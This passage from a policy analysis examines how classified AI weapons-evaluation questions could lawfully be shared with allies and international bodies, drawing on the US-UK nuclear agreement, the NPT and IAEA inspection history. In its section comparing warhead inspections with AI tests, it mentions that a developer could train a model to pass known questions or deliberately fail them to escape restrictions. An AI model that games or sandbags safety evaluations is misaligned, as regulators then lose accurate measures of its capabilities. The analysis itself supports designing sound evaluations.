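Meeting in a third country makes matters worse, because both the test and the model would cross a border and need a license. Each side could instead run its own test at home and exchange scores, which is probably legal in most cases, but scores from different questions and graders would not be comparable. A Chinese test of an American model faces the same problem, because China may not allow the questions to leave the country and the US government can cut off access to American models, as it did in June 2026.

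Open models avoid the problem. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the draft threshold, and that developers anywhere can download it and run it on their own computers. Moonshot has since released the full weights of a larger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). An American nuclear laboratory can put either model on a classified computer and ask it questions that contain Restricted Data, without telling anyone in China. Foreign governments can therefore test open models most thoroughly, but nobody can recall those models if a test finds a danger.

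## The 1958 US–UK agreement: how Restricted Data is lawfully shared with an ally

The United States has shared nuclear weapons secrets with Britain since 1958 under the Mutual Defence Agreement. If NNSA wanted to give a British tester a test question containing Restricted Data, this agreement would be the obvious legal route. But its drafters were thinking of warheads and submarines, so whether it covers AI testing depends on how officials interpret a few of its clauses.

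### Which secrets may go to which countries

Section 141 of the Atomic Energy Act bars the United States from exchanging Restricted Data with other nations except as section 144 authorizes. Other nuclear information can go abroad without an agreement for cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Section 144, which comes directly after the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, opens four channels. Each requires an agreement for cooperation.

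| Paragraph | Who may receive the data | What the data may concern | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144(a) | Another nation | Civilian reactors, production of special nuclear material, health and safety, and other peaceful uses | Nothing on the design or fabrication of weapons |
| 144(b) | Another nation, or a regional defense organization that includes the United States | Defense plans, training, the nuclear capabilities of potential enemies, and compatible delivery systems | The recipient contributes substantially to mutual defense |
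| 144(c) | Another nation | Atomic weapons and military reactors | The same; for weapons data, the recipient must also have made "substantial progress" on weapons of its own and need the data to improve them |
| 144(d) | Another nation | Control of weapons and fissile material, verification of a treaty, and common classification standards | The exchange promotes the security of both countries |

For the last three channels, the President must also find that sharing the data will not create an unreasonable risk to defense and security. Congress had exchanges with Russia on dismantling weapons in mind when it added 144(d) in 1994.

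The United States can share weapon design information with an ally under 144(b) as well as 144(c). Until 1958, the Act barred the military from giving allies data that would reveal important information about the nuclear components of a weapon. Congress removed that bar and expressly included design information in what 144(b) allows. The two paragraphs still differ in purpose, since 144(b) is meant to help an ally plan for nuclear war and 144(c) is meant to help it build better weapons.

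Section 144 does not define "substantial progress", but the condition clearly excludes a country with no weapons program. This makes sense as a way to avoid creating new nuclear powers, but it works badly for AI testing, because a country without nuclear weapons has few experts of its own who could write good test questions.

An international body would have even more trouble. Section 124 (*International atomic pool*) lets a group of nations receive civilian data through section 144(a), which excludes weapon design. The secretariat of an AI treaty is unlikely to count as a regional defense organization. A treaty could in principle change this, because section 121 (*Effect of international arrangements*) suspends any part of the Act that conflicts with a later international arrangement.

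### What Congress and the President must do

Under Section 123, an agreement for cooperation must state the terms, duration and scope of the cooperation, and the other country must give several guaranties. Most concern nuclear material. The one relevant to a test item is a promise not to pass Restricted Data to unauthorized persons, or beyond the country's own jurisdiction, without American consent. The President can waive some requirements for civilian agreements but not for military ones.

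The Energy or Defense Secretary submits a military agreement to the President, while the State Department negotiates civilian ones. The President must approve the military agreement and find in writing that it will promote the common defense and security without putting them at unreasonable risk. The agreement then goes to the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses of Congress for 60 days of continuous session.

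The agreement can then take effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Before 1985, Congress could block an agreement with a concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. The President can veto a joint resolution, so opponents now usually need a two-thirds majority in each house.

Secrecy has long made it awkward for Congress to review these agreements. Ramey recalls in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that in 1958 House members asked how they would learn about problems with a military agreement. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy assured them that the committee would keep them informed.

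Congress reviews the agreement but not each document later shared under it. The President has delegated to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy the power to authorize exchanges under sections 144(b) and 144(c). So if the British agreement already covers AI test items, officials could share them without returning to Congress.

### How Britain qualified

Britain had worked with the United States on the first atomic bombs, but the 1946 Act largely ended the exchange of secrets. The two governments made a limited agreement on atomic information in 1955, but the bar on sharing important design data remained. Britain meanwhile developed its own hydrogen bomb. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a British defense official, told a House of Lords committee that the 1958 agreement came shortly after Britain's first successful thermonuclear test, according to the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the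 UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024).

Congress amended the Act on July 2, 1958, and the two governments signed the agreement the next day. Its preamble records that both countries "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". That progress is the condition in 144(c), and Britain qualified for help with advanced weapons by showing that it could build them on its own.

The agreement also covers naval reactors, and a 1959 amendment let Britain buy weapon components, as Prime Minister Macmillan told Parliament that May (Hansard). The agreement does not allow either country to give the other a complete nuclear weapon. Under the partnership, Britain carried out 24 underground nuclear tests in Nevada between 1962 and 1991 and shared the data with the Americans.

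Pitt-Rashid called the agreement unique in its breadth and depth. He accepted that Britain gains more from it, though American scientists value a second opinion from their counterparts at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). AWE designs and maintains Britain's warheads and employs about 7,000 people at its main site, Aldermaston, so Britain has many specialists who could judge a nuclear item in an AI test.

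### The 2024 amendment

The two governments have amended the agreement ten times, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The change that drew most of the attention in 2024 removed the expiry date from the provisions on transfers of material and equipment. The governments previously had to extend those provisions regularly, most recently every ten years.

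Several members of the Lords committee objected that Parliament would lose its regular chance to examine the agreement. Pitt-Rashid had described many of the amendments as housekeeping, but agreed under questioning not to use that word for this one. The change did not affect information sharing, which never had an expiry date. Either government can end the main information article on one year's notice, though the recipient must keep protecting what it has received.

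For AI tests, the rewritten Article II matters more. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) lists the information the two countries may exchange, which includes:

- "Atomic Information", meaning Restricted Data, Formerly Restricted Data and the British equivalent;
- other related classified information;
- related unclassified information under government or export controls.

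The article then lists "support of nuclear threat reduction capabilities" among its purposes. The Energy Department describes threat reduction as keeping nuclear materials from non-state actors and countering terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. A test of whether an AI model would help terrorists build a bomb seems to fit that description.

The new wording should not be read too broadly, because neither government seems to have thought it was opening a new field of cooperation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* describes the changes to Article II as updates to terminology and classification language. President Biden's letter to Congress, the White House's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), also presents them as clarifications.

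Even between allies, the 2024 amendment took almost seven months from joint recommendation to entry into force, not counting the negotiations. *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Amendment to the 1958 Agreement* (Biden, 2024) records that the Defense and Energy Secretaries sent their recommendation on April 19. Biden made the required finding on July 16, and the governments signed on July 25. The amendment took effect on November 14, according to the catalogue entry for the US treaty print, *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom*.

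### More allies, less information

NATO has a separate 1964 agreement on American atomic information. Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 31 parties, including Finland and Sweden, which joined in 2024. The agreement uses the four purposes in 144(b) and has no equivalent of the British provision on improving weapons.

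The *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, as published by the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv, has an annex that lets the United States tell its allies about the yields and locations of weapons available to NATO, their effects and safety features, how to deliver them, and the capabilities of enemy nations. The allies may use this information only for NATO's defense plans and activities, and for developing delivery systems. NATO kept the annex secret until 2000, according to a US status list for the agreement.

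A member state may show the information only to those of its own nationals who have a clearance and a reason to see it. Nobody may copy a Secret document without American approval, except in an emergency. Each recipient must check every year that it still has all its documents. NATO also inspects the recipients at least once a year and gives its reports to the United States.

An AI test item would fit this agreement poorly. The annex mentions the capabilities of enemy "nations", not terrorists, and does not list weapon design. A catch-all entry lets American officials add other information that NATO needs, but they would have to explain why a NATO mission required a test of a commercial chatbot. They might be able to if, for example, NATO planned to use the chatbot in its own nuclear planning.

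Some other allies also have bilateral agreements with the United States, though the U.S. Department of Energy calls Britain's the most comprehensive. The preamble to Canada's agreement, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1959), cites both countries' contributions to their mutual defense. Such contributions are a condition in section 144(b).

### Could NNSA give Britain a nuclear test item?

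The 1958 agreement probably allows the United States to share AI weapons tests containing Restricted Data with the UK, if the recipient is the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) and both governments want the exchange. This is an inference from the agreement's text, because neither government appears to have published a view on whether it covers AI tests.

The main difficulty is the purpose of the exchange. Article II(B), the provision on weapon design, applies only if Britain needs the information to improve its own weapons, and Britain would want a test question about how a warhead works in order to grade an AI model. Article II(A) is more promising because it covers Restricted Data that the two governments jointly consider necessary for purposes such as evaluating the capabilities of potential enemies. The threat reduction sentence supports a broad reading of those purposes.

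A cautious lawyer would point out that the sentence only interprets the existing purposes. The agreement can't authorize more than the Act does, and section 144(b) doesn't mention threat reduction. It refers to enemies' capabilities in the "employment" of atomic weapons, which most naturally means using weapons they already have. Officials would have to argue that if a model helps an enemy get a bomb, it changes what that enemy can do with one. The argument is reasonable, especially since the preamble treats the spread of weapons technology to "sub-State actors" as a danger to both countries, but a stricter reading is possible.

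Britain's use of the item raises a similar problem. Article V(C) generally allows the recipient to use what it receives only to prepare or carry out defense plans, including the evaluation of enemy capabilities. Advising an AI company on its safeguards does not seem to fit that purpose. The article makes exceptions for uses that the agreement specifically authorizes and for civil uses that the governments agree on. A written understanding on AI testing could settle the point, but it could not contradict the agreement.

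### Who could see the item

AWE would be the easiest recipient because it already handles American nuclear secrets. The agreement doesn't exclude UK AISI, which is part of the British government, but Article VI lets the United States specify the categories of people who may see what it sends, so it could limit an item to AWE staff or to cleared British nationals. AISI would need cleared staff and suitable computers, and NNSA might see little benefit in adding a second institution.

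AWE could instead run the test for AISI and share only the score, so AISI would learn how the model did without seeing the questions. Both governments would have to review the result before AISI published it, because Article IX requires this for information derived from an exchange. A total score should normally pass review, but detailed comments on the model's mistakes might not.

Under any of these arrangements, a British scientist who typed the question into the AI company's ordinary service would be sending Restricted Data to servers run by people without authority to receive it. AWE would therefore need a copy of the model on a classified computer. That is simple for an open model, but the developer of a closed American model would have to agree and might need an export license for the weights. It could be easier for cleared British scientists to travel to an American laboratory where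 NNSA already has the model, much as earlier British scientists took their warheads to Nevada for testing.

Britain could not pass the item on by its own authority. Under Article VII, it may share American information with another country or an international organization only if the United States has met its own legal requirements for sending it there and gives permission, or has already shared the same information with that recipient. The AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June, but neither country could receive an American nuclear question through those arrangements. Germany is a party to the NATO agreement, which has narrower purposes. AUKUS, Australia's nuclear pact with Britain and the United States, covers submarine propulsion but not weapons.

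If AWE wrote nuclear test questions, NNSA could receive them under the same articles and would face the same limits on passing them on. The agreement would not help with sharing a private ricin question, because it covers export-controlled information only when that information relates to atomic matters.

Neither government appears to have said officially that the two countries test AI models together for nuclear risks. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a memorandum under which the American and British AI institutes planned at least one joint exercise on a "publicly accessible model". But NNSA and AWE may have a secret arrangement. Biden sent Congress a classified addendum with the 2024 amendment, and the two governments do not normally publish what they exchange.

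## How international inspectors have handled nuclear weapons secrets

The United States can share nuclear secrets with Britain partly because Britain already has nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) limits what it can share with most other countries, and Congress cannot lift that limit. Article I bars the five states that may hold nuclear weapons under the treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) from transferring them to anyone. They also may not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce a country without such weapons to make or acquire them. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek or receive such help.

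The treaty does not define assistance, and Article I does not mention information. The article is narrower than the born-secret doctrine in one way, because it depends on whether a disclosure would help someone get a weapon, not just on the subject. But no official can license an exception, so a President could authorize a transfer under American law and still break the treaty.

How Article I applies to an international secretariat is less obvious, because a secretariat is not a state. Thomas Shea ran a project at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on inspecting American and Russian weapons material. In *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, Shea (2001) took the strict view that neither country could declare the properties of secret weapon components to the Agency without violating Article I. Presumably this is because an international body's staff come from many countries and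 may take what they learn home. On this view, an American official could not give an AI secretariat a question about bomb design with a confirmed answer, at least if staff from countries without nuclear weapons could read it. A question that would not help anyone build a bomb should be acceptable under Article I, even if American law still classifies it.

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly bars every member from transferring biological weapons to anyone, or helping any state, group of states or international organization to make or acquire them. Because no member may have biological weapons, there is no group of lawful possessors who could share design secrets. Showing a secretariat a question for testing an AI model is not obviously help with making a weapon, but a detailed protocol could become such help if it leaked. The Convention has no inspectorate, so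 inspectors' practical experience with weapons secrets is mostly nuclear.

### Iraq

The IAEA normally checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, which does not require knowing how to design a bomb. Its statute bars it from spreading weapon designs, and its staff have no formal security clearances. Inspectors typically come from more than 100 countries without nuclear weapons. Even so, the Agency has had to investigate three weapons programs since 1991. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part each time, describes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* how the Agency handled these investigations.

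After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency formed an Action Team to handle the nuclear part and borrowed specialists from the laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services of a few countries. In September 1991, a mostly American group of inspectors raided two office buildings and seized thousands of pages. Iraq held the inspectors in a parking lot for several days before letting them leave with documents. The agency had two especially useful progress reports on the weapons program translated in Vienna.

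The team routinely sent its findings to the five permanent members of the Security Council, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Iraq eventually submitted a declaration of its program that was hundreds of pages long. Because some sections were sensitive, the team never released the whole document beyond those five governments. The Council's ten other members therefore had to judge Iraq without the complete text.

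Secrets leaked anyway. Some inspectors showed classified maps and aerial photographs to Iraqi officials to speed things up. When the head of Iraq's weapons program defected in 1995, UN officials brought an interpreter to the interview, and the defector objected: "He works for me!" The worst release of design information that Kelley mentions came from a US Army office, which posted part of a draft of Iraq's declaration online without redactions. The posted material included information on bomb design, so the Agency's team had to ask the United States to take it down.

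The inspectors reached a conclusion despite the limits on who could read the documents, though they also had sites, equipment and people to examine. By March 2003 they had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, and a large American search after the invasion confirmed virtually all of their findings.

In those last months, a French-led group developed a method for handling digital evidence. It made two exact copies of each computer drive it searched and calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit. It left one copy with the Iraqis under an Agency seal so that the Iraqis could prove any tampering.

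### South Africa

South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had built and dismantled a small nuclear arsenal. It invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check, although no treaty required it to open the weapons program. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that South Africa had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before the announcement.

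The Agency sent senior safeguards staff to South Africa, with help from nuclear weapons experts. Kelley recalls being the only vetted weapons engineer the Agency employed and spending about 30 days in the field on the weapons question. South African officials showed some of the team what was left of the components.

The inspectors worked mostly from records that did not reveal the weapons' design. They compared the serial numbers on surviving components with the log books for each weapon. They also audited transfers of highly enriched uranium between the state arms company and the atomic energy corporation, and concluded that all the uranium supplied for weapons had come back. South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experimental devices, so the inspectors could not audit that uranium in the same way.

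The team then recommended that South Africa destroy most of the remaining evidence. It should destroy components so thoroughly that nobody could measure their critical dimensions, recognize their purpose, or rebuild one faster than they could design a new one. South Africa could keep the archive records for three months in case questions came up, and should then destroy those too.

This protected the secrets but made it hard for anyone to review the work. Kelley adds that in the late 1990s the Agency lost its files on the daily inspections, and that it shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. The Agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

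### Libya

Libya gave up its nuclear program in December 2003 and revealed that it had drawings and instructions for a bomb, which it had received through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The Agency chose two inspectors, Kelley and a French colleague, to read them. Both were weapons engineers with clearances from their own governments, and both came from nuclear-weapon states, so Article I was not an obstacle. They had one day with the documents.

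The inspectors also worked under rules much like the US "no comment" rule, so they could neither confirm nor deny that the drawings were accurate. They therefore reported only that the drawings showed metal and explosive parts in an arrangement consistent with an implosion weapon, and that the Agency could not determine whether the device would work.

The inspectors were still able to use what they learned. They listed the machines and materials needed to build the device and visited about 20 Libyan sites to look for them. They could do much of this without showing anyone the drawings, because furnaces and machine tools are not secret.

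Nobody wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to keep Libya's nuclear weapon design documents, because its security was too weak. The director general at first wanted to destroy them in Libya, but then accepted that they were legal evidence. They went to secure sites in Britain and the United States and remained the IAEA's property. Even the American mission to the IAEA in Vienna could not hold them, because it lacked approval to store weapon designs. VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004) reports that the drawings reached Washington under seal and that American experts were to open them with UN officials present. Ordinary forensic work could continue, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) mentions tests to date the printing and trace the paper.

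The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) found no indication that Libya had worked on developing a weapon. It called Libya's statement that it had taken no concrete steps with the design "not inconsistent" with the Agency's findings. The Agency uses this phrase when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible evidence against it. The Agency had also learned that members of the network held weapons information in electronic form, so securing Libya's documents did not remove the danger.

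### From secret measurement to yes or no

In Iraq, South Africa and Libya, somebody with a clearance had to see the secret information. The United States, Russia and the Agency ran the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002 to look for a way to avoid that. The two countries were considering putting plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent international inspection. Turning it all into unclassified forms first could have taken decades, so the two countries wanted inspectors to be able to check intact weapon components.

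The project's experts reviewed every measurement method they could think of and concluded that the raw data from any of them could reveal weapon secrets. They therefore designed an information barrier. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* lists three properties that it would check: whether plutonium was present, its mix of isotopes and its mass. The process works roughly as follows:

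1. The parties agree in advance on an unclassified reference value for each property.
2. The host country puts the closed container into a sealed enclosure with radiation detectors.
3. One detector measures gamma rays, which show the proportions of the plutonium isotopes. Another counts neutrons that arrive together, which come mostly from plutonium-240.
4. A computer inside the enclosure calculates the total mass. If the neutrons indicate *m* grams of plutonium-240, and that isotope makes up a fraction *f* of the plutonium, the total is *m/f*.
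5. The computer compares each result with its reference value.
6. A display outside shows only whether each result is above or below that value.

Suppose the reference value for mass is 2 kilograms. The detectors find 240 grams of plutonium-240, which is 6 percent of the plutonium, so the total is 4 kilograms. The inspector sees only that the mass is above the reference value. A security system shuts the equipment down if anyone opens the enclosure.

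The protection depends on fixing the reference value. An inspector who could keep changing it could halve the range of possible masses with each answer. Starting from a range of 0 to 8 kilograms, ten well-chosen questions would narrow that to a range of about 8 grams.

A "yes" shows only that an object has properties expected of a weapon component, which a fake could have too. Persbo and Bjorningstad point out that opening a weapon to make sure would reveal its design, so inspectors have to accept some uncertainty.

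### Trusting the equipment

The host country worries that the equipment might secretly transmit data, while the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to show "yes" every time. Under the Trilateral plan, manufacturers in the host country would build the equipment, and the host's security officials would certify that it could not leak data. The Agency then had to satisfy itself that the equipment had not been rigged.

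Part of the answer was to supply plutonium samples with known properties, some of which should pass every check and some of which should fail. The samples meant to fail would expose a machine that reported a pass every time. But a machine rigged with more sophistication might recognize the samples and give false results only for real components. Shea called authentication the Agency's most challenging task, and VCDNP lists it among the problems the initiative left unresolved.

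By late 2001 the parties were arranging contracts for a first working system and had reached the ninth draft of a model agreement, but they had not settled who would pay for inspections. The initiative then ended, which Shea blamed on politics in a later conference summary, saying that new administrations in the United States and Russia decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Kelley gives a more technical reason, that the two countries might have tolerated loopholes between themselves but judged the risk of leaks to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons too high.

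Both explanations may be right, since governments that had lost interest would have had little reason to solve the remaining problems. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Kelley's explanation matters more for an AI treaty because it suggests that a barrier good enough for two nuclear powers may not be good enough for a body with worldwide membership.

### Britain and Norway swap roles

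Britain and Norway had a harder version of this problem, because Norway has no nuclear weapons and could not lawfully receive help acquiring them. Britain offered in 2005 to work with other countries on verifying the dismantling of warheads, and research with Norway began in 2007, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012). Hoibraten (2011) describes it as the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without.

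The UK and Norway avoided sharing British secrets by swapping roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed country with an imaginary warhead and built a mock dismantling site, and British staff played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. In December 2008 the two sides visited the facilities and negotiated what the inspectors could do. A full practice inspection followed in June 2009 and included the first field test of two information barrier prototypes the countries had designed together (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010).

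Joint design helps each side understand the equipment before it holds any secrets, but does not guarantee that the machine used in an inspection matches the design. The exercises also tested "managed access", procedures that let inspectors into a sensitive site while keeping certain things out of view. By 2015 the researchers had added a separate line of work on whether people would trust the whole process, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

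The work never led to routine inspections, most likely because no treaty requires a nuclear-armed state to let foreigners verify the dismantling of its warheads, so inspectors have had nothing to use the equipment on. Later exercises have been fairly encouraging. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, from a partnership of states with and without nuclear weapons, concluded that information barriers and suitable procedures should make international monitoring possible, though "tough challenges remain".

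Britain and the United States could discuss what a barrier had to hide, which Britain could not do with Norway. The US Department of Energy (2017) credits the 1958 agreement with giving the two countries a secure setting in which to develop ways of protecting secrets from inspectors.

### The 1994 amendment for exchanges with Russia

Congress also tried a more direct approach in October 1994, when it added section 144(d) to the Atomic Energy Act with Russia in mind. The text, in the U.S. Code's *International cooperation*, allows exchanges with "another nation" to help verify a treaty, even one that doesn't concern nuclear weapons. It doesn't mention Russia or dismantlement.

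The same law repealed a 1992 provision on public disclosure. According to a note in the U.S. Code, that provision would have let the President publicly release secret data on the American stockpile if the United States and former Soviet republics had reached a reciprocal agreement. Congress kept the idea of mutual disclosure but made it confidential.

There appears to be no public evidence that the United States ever sent Russia Restricted Data under the amendment. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on keeping warheads and their materials safe and secure during dismantling. Such information can be unclassified, so the agreement does not show whether any Restricted Data was sent. The amendment could not have solved the Trilateral Initiative's legal problem, because the IAEA is not a nation.

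### What carries over to AI tests

Nobody appears to have built an information barrier for an AI weapons test, but several of the inspectors' practices have a plausible AI version.

| Inspection practice | Possible AI version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared experts read the documents for everyone else | Scientists from nuclear-weapon states run the nuclear test and report the result | Other countries must trust them, and biology has no equivalent group of states |
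| Documents stay in a national vault under an international seal | The test stays with the state that wrote it, and other parties hold its digital fingerprint | The fingerprint shows that the questions have not changed, not that they are any good |
| Known samples check the equipment | Models of known ability take the test first | Rigged software might recognize them |
| Both sides design the equipment | Both sides write and inspect the testing software | Someone could swap the software later |
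| The display shows only "above" or "below" | The parties fix a pass mark and see only whether the model reached it | Nobody outside can find errors in the questions or grading |

Warhead inspections differ from AI tests mainly because a warhead's physical properties are fixed. Four kilograms of plutonium weighs the same even if its owner knows exactly how inspectors will measure it. An AI developer that has seen the test questions can train its model to answer them, or to fail them if a high score would bring restrictions. Inspectors could use the same plutonium threshold for thousands of components, but they would have to replace an AI test question as soon as a developer might have seen it.

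An information barrier for AI tests would have to protect both sides' secrets. In the Trilateral design, only the host's secrets went into the machine, so the host could build it and keep it. In an AI test, the tester brings secret questions, the developer brings secret weights, and the model's answers may be dangerous for either to read. Whichever side owns the computer has an advantage. The two sides might guard the computer jointly and erase everything except the result, but then nobody could check the transcript to investigate a surprising score.

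AI tests can also require more judgment than nuclear measurements. Physicists everywhere agree on what a kilogram is, but AI test scores have no common unit. A multiple-choice test would fit behind a barrier fairly easily, but a long answer about weapon design would need an expert or another AI model to grade it inside the enclosure. The other side would have to accept that grader's judgment without seeing its work.

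Even the yes-or-no result of an AI weapons test can be more sensitive than the result of a warhead inspection. A "yes" about a model that anyone can download would tell a would-be bomb-maker which model to use, while a "yes" about a sealed container of plutonium helps nobody build a bomb.

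## What treaty provisions and national exemptions would permit sharing

An agency could remove some barriers to sharing AI weapons tests in a few weeks, but removing others would require a treaty. In the United States, the Commerce and State departments can relax their own export rules. Creating a new way to share Restricted Data would require an agreement for cooperation, an act of Congress or a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would remain in force even if Congress changed the law.

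### Agency guidance

The easiest step is for the agencies to explain the rules they already have. Bloomfield and colleagues want the Commerce and State departments to publish guidance on AI biosecurity tests that would:

- confirm that genuine testing serves US national security;
- explain which licenses suit it, including those that last several years;
- set up faster reviews with guaranteed response times;
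- confirm that testers do not need a license under the EAR's ban on assisting weapons programs.

The government would give up almost nothing by agreeing to the last point, since such prosecutions are unlikely anyway. Guaranteed response times would probably matter more, because a company that knows it will get an answer in ten days can plan a test around the wait.

Guidance cannot waive a license requirement, though. The EAR require a license to show a private ricin protocol to a Canadian, and the Commerce Department would have to amend the regulation to change that. Guidance could therefore confirm that some items are outside the rules, but it could not provide the general authorizations that Lehane requested for OpenAI.

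The Department of Energy could publish examples of nuclear test questions that it presumes to be unclassified, and give AI companies a secure way to submit other questions, with a deadline for its reply. A physicist without a clearance would no longer have to describe a possible nuclear secret in an ordinary letter. But the department could not promise that a private answer was never born secret, because a court might read the Atomic Energy Act differently.

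Agencies can also withdraw guidance as quickly as they issue it, and the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic shows how suddenly they can tighten the rules.

### An EAR exception and an ITAR exemption

Bloomfield and colleagues also propose a license exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the ITAR, which would let approved organizations work with foreign specialists without applying for a license each time. Under the conditions they suggest, the specialists might have to come from specified low-risk countries, and the organization might have to screen its staff, follow biosecurity procedures, keep its test records for the government to review and undergo periodic compliance audits. The proposal would also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, because companies usually run them all together.

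OpenAI's request is looser. It mentions "vetted personnel" but not audits, record-keeping or a list of countries.

The condition on low-risk countries would make the EAR exception much less useful. Companies can already share most pathogen and toxin technology with Australia Group members without a license, so an exception limited to similar countries would mainly add ricin and saxitoxin. It would not help a Brazilian or Chinese virologist. The government could drop the condition and rely on screening individuals, but it would then be trusting companies to judge people its own officials normally review.

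The ITAR exemption would change more, because even British specialists now need approval to see a question about turning an agent into a weapon. The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR, generally lets the President exempt a whole country from licensing only after the two governments conclude a binding agreement. An exemption for a particular activity, such as testing by approved organizations, would probably avoid this requirement, but government lawyers would still have to be satisfied that it was not in effect a country exemption.

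The record-keeping condition gives regulators the transcripts they need to find out whether a company has abused the exception. But if every approved company keeps its most dangerous transcripts for years, each archive becomes worth stealing. The rule could require companies to store the transcripts on computers without an internet connection and delete them after an audit.

Writing in Just Security, the Law Reform Institute proposes narrowing the controls differently, with strict rules for the most sensitive technology and more flexible ones for the rest. It also wants officials to consider whether foreign models can already provide the same information. The EAR let the Commerce Department relax a control when comparable items are available abroad, but officials assess items one at a time. For AI tests, they could check whether an open Chinese model gives the same answer to the same question.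 If it does, that would be a fair reason to release the prompt, but a weaker reason to release a reference answer that experts have checked, since someone who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't know whether it is right.

An American export exemption would not permit sharing Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act separately forbids it. The exemption would also cover only transfers from the United States. A British institute sending back its own weapons questions would need permission under British law, and a laboratory in Paris would need permission under EU rules. Each government would therefore have to adopt a similar exemption.

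### Adding an AI testing body to License Exception GOV

License Exception GOV lets companies send most items to allied governments. A worldwide AI testing body would not qualify, because some of its members would not be "cooperating governments". The Commerce Department could make the body eligible by naming it in the rule, as it has done for the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

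The OPCW provision is a useful precedent because the organization's inspectors come from many countries, including some that the United States does not trust with weapons technology. The eCFR text still permits the release of controlled technology relating to an inspection site, provided that the confidentiality of business information is strictly protected. The permission covers what inspectors see, what Americans tell them, and the later use abroad of knowledge acquired in the United States.

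A similar provision for AI tests could permit the release of test items, grading guides and transcripts to the body's staff for official testing. It could also require the body to keep "effective control" of what it receives, as the OPCW must. However, OPCW inspectors see technology incidentally while checking a site, whereas an AI testing body would want a collection of the most informative questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention also obliges the United States to admit inspectors, and Commerce would be unlikely to give an AI body comparable access until a treaty was in place.

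A smaller amendment to GOV would help sooner. GOV lets companies support an American program with a foreign government or international organization if they have a contract and written authorization from the head of the responsible agency. The authorization must list the items, the recipients and any limits on passing on the technology. This route currently excludes anything under chemical or biological weapons controls. If Commerce removed that exclusion for AI safety tests, a company could send a test item about toxins to a government laboratory in Brazil under a CAISI program.

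GOV may already permit this kind of sharing, though nobody has publicly tried to use it this way. One line authorizes exports that the Defense or Energy Department requests or directs in writing, and it does not exclude biological items. The NNSA is part of the Energy Department, so the department could perhaps direct a company to send a ricin item to a foreign partner. The line is very short and its drafters surely did not have AI tests in mind, so a company should ask the Commerce Department before relying on it. The line would not cover items under the ITAR.

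### The case against exemptions

Opponents of these exemptions can fairly object that every new holder of a test could leak it. Suppose each institution has a 1 percent chance of a leak each year, independently of the others. With ten holders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent a year. With thirty, it is about 26 percent. The true figures are unknown, but the risk rises with the number of holders. A leak would ruin the test, and nobody can recall a file once it is online.

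Diversion is harder to detect because a laboratory could use a test honestly and also pass the answers to a weapons program. Auditors can check its computers but not what its staff remember. A good answer key would be valuable to such a program because it shows which methods work. The Law Reform Institute says of chatbots that the harm comes from the information itself, however someone obtained it. The same applies to test answers, so an exemption based on the recipient's good purpose does not make them less dangerous.

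Exempting AI companies because their work prevents harm could also set a precedent. Vaccine makers and companies that screen DNA orders could reasonably ask for an exemption too. Other governments could copy the exemption with weaker conditions and approve a military laboratory as a "safety tester".

These objections are much weaker for allies than for other countries. Exports of toxin technology to Australia Group members once needed a license, and the Commerce Department's record of approvals suggests that this requirement stopped few bad transfers. The objections are also weaker for prompts than for answer keys. They are strongest for a full test on turning an agent into a weapon, held by an organization with worldwide membership. A sensible exemption would probably start with allied institutes and individual test items, and exclude complete question banks.

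### An agreement for cooperation to verify a treaty

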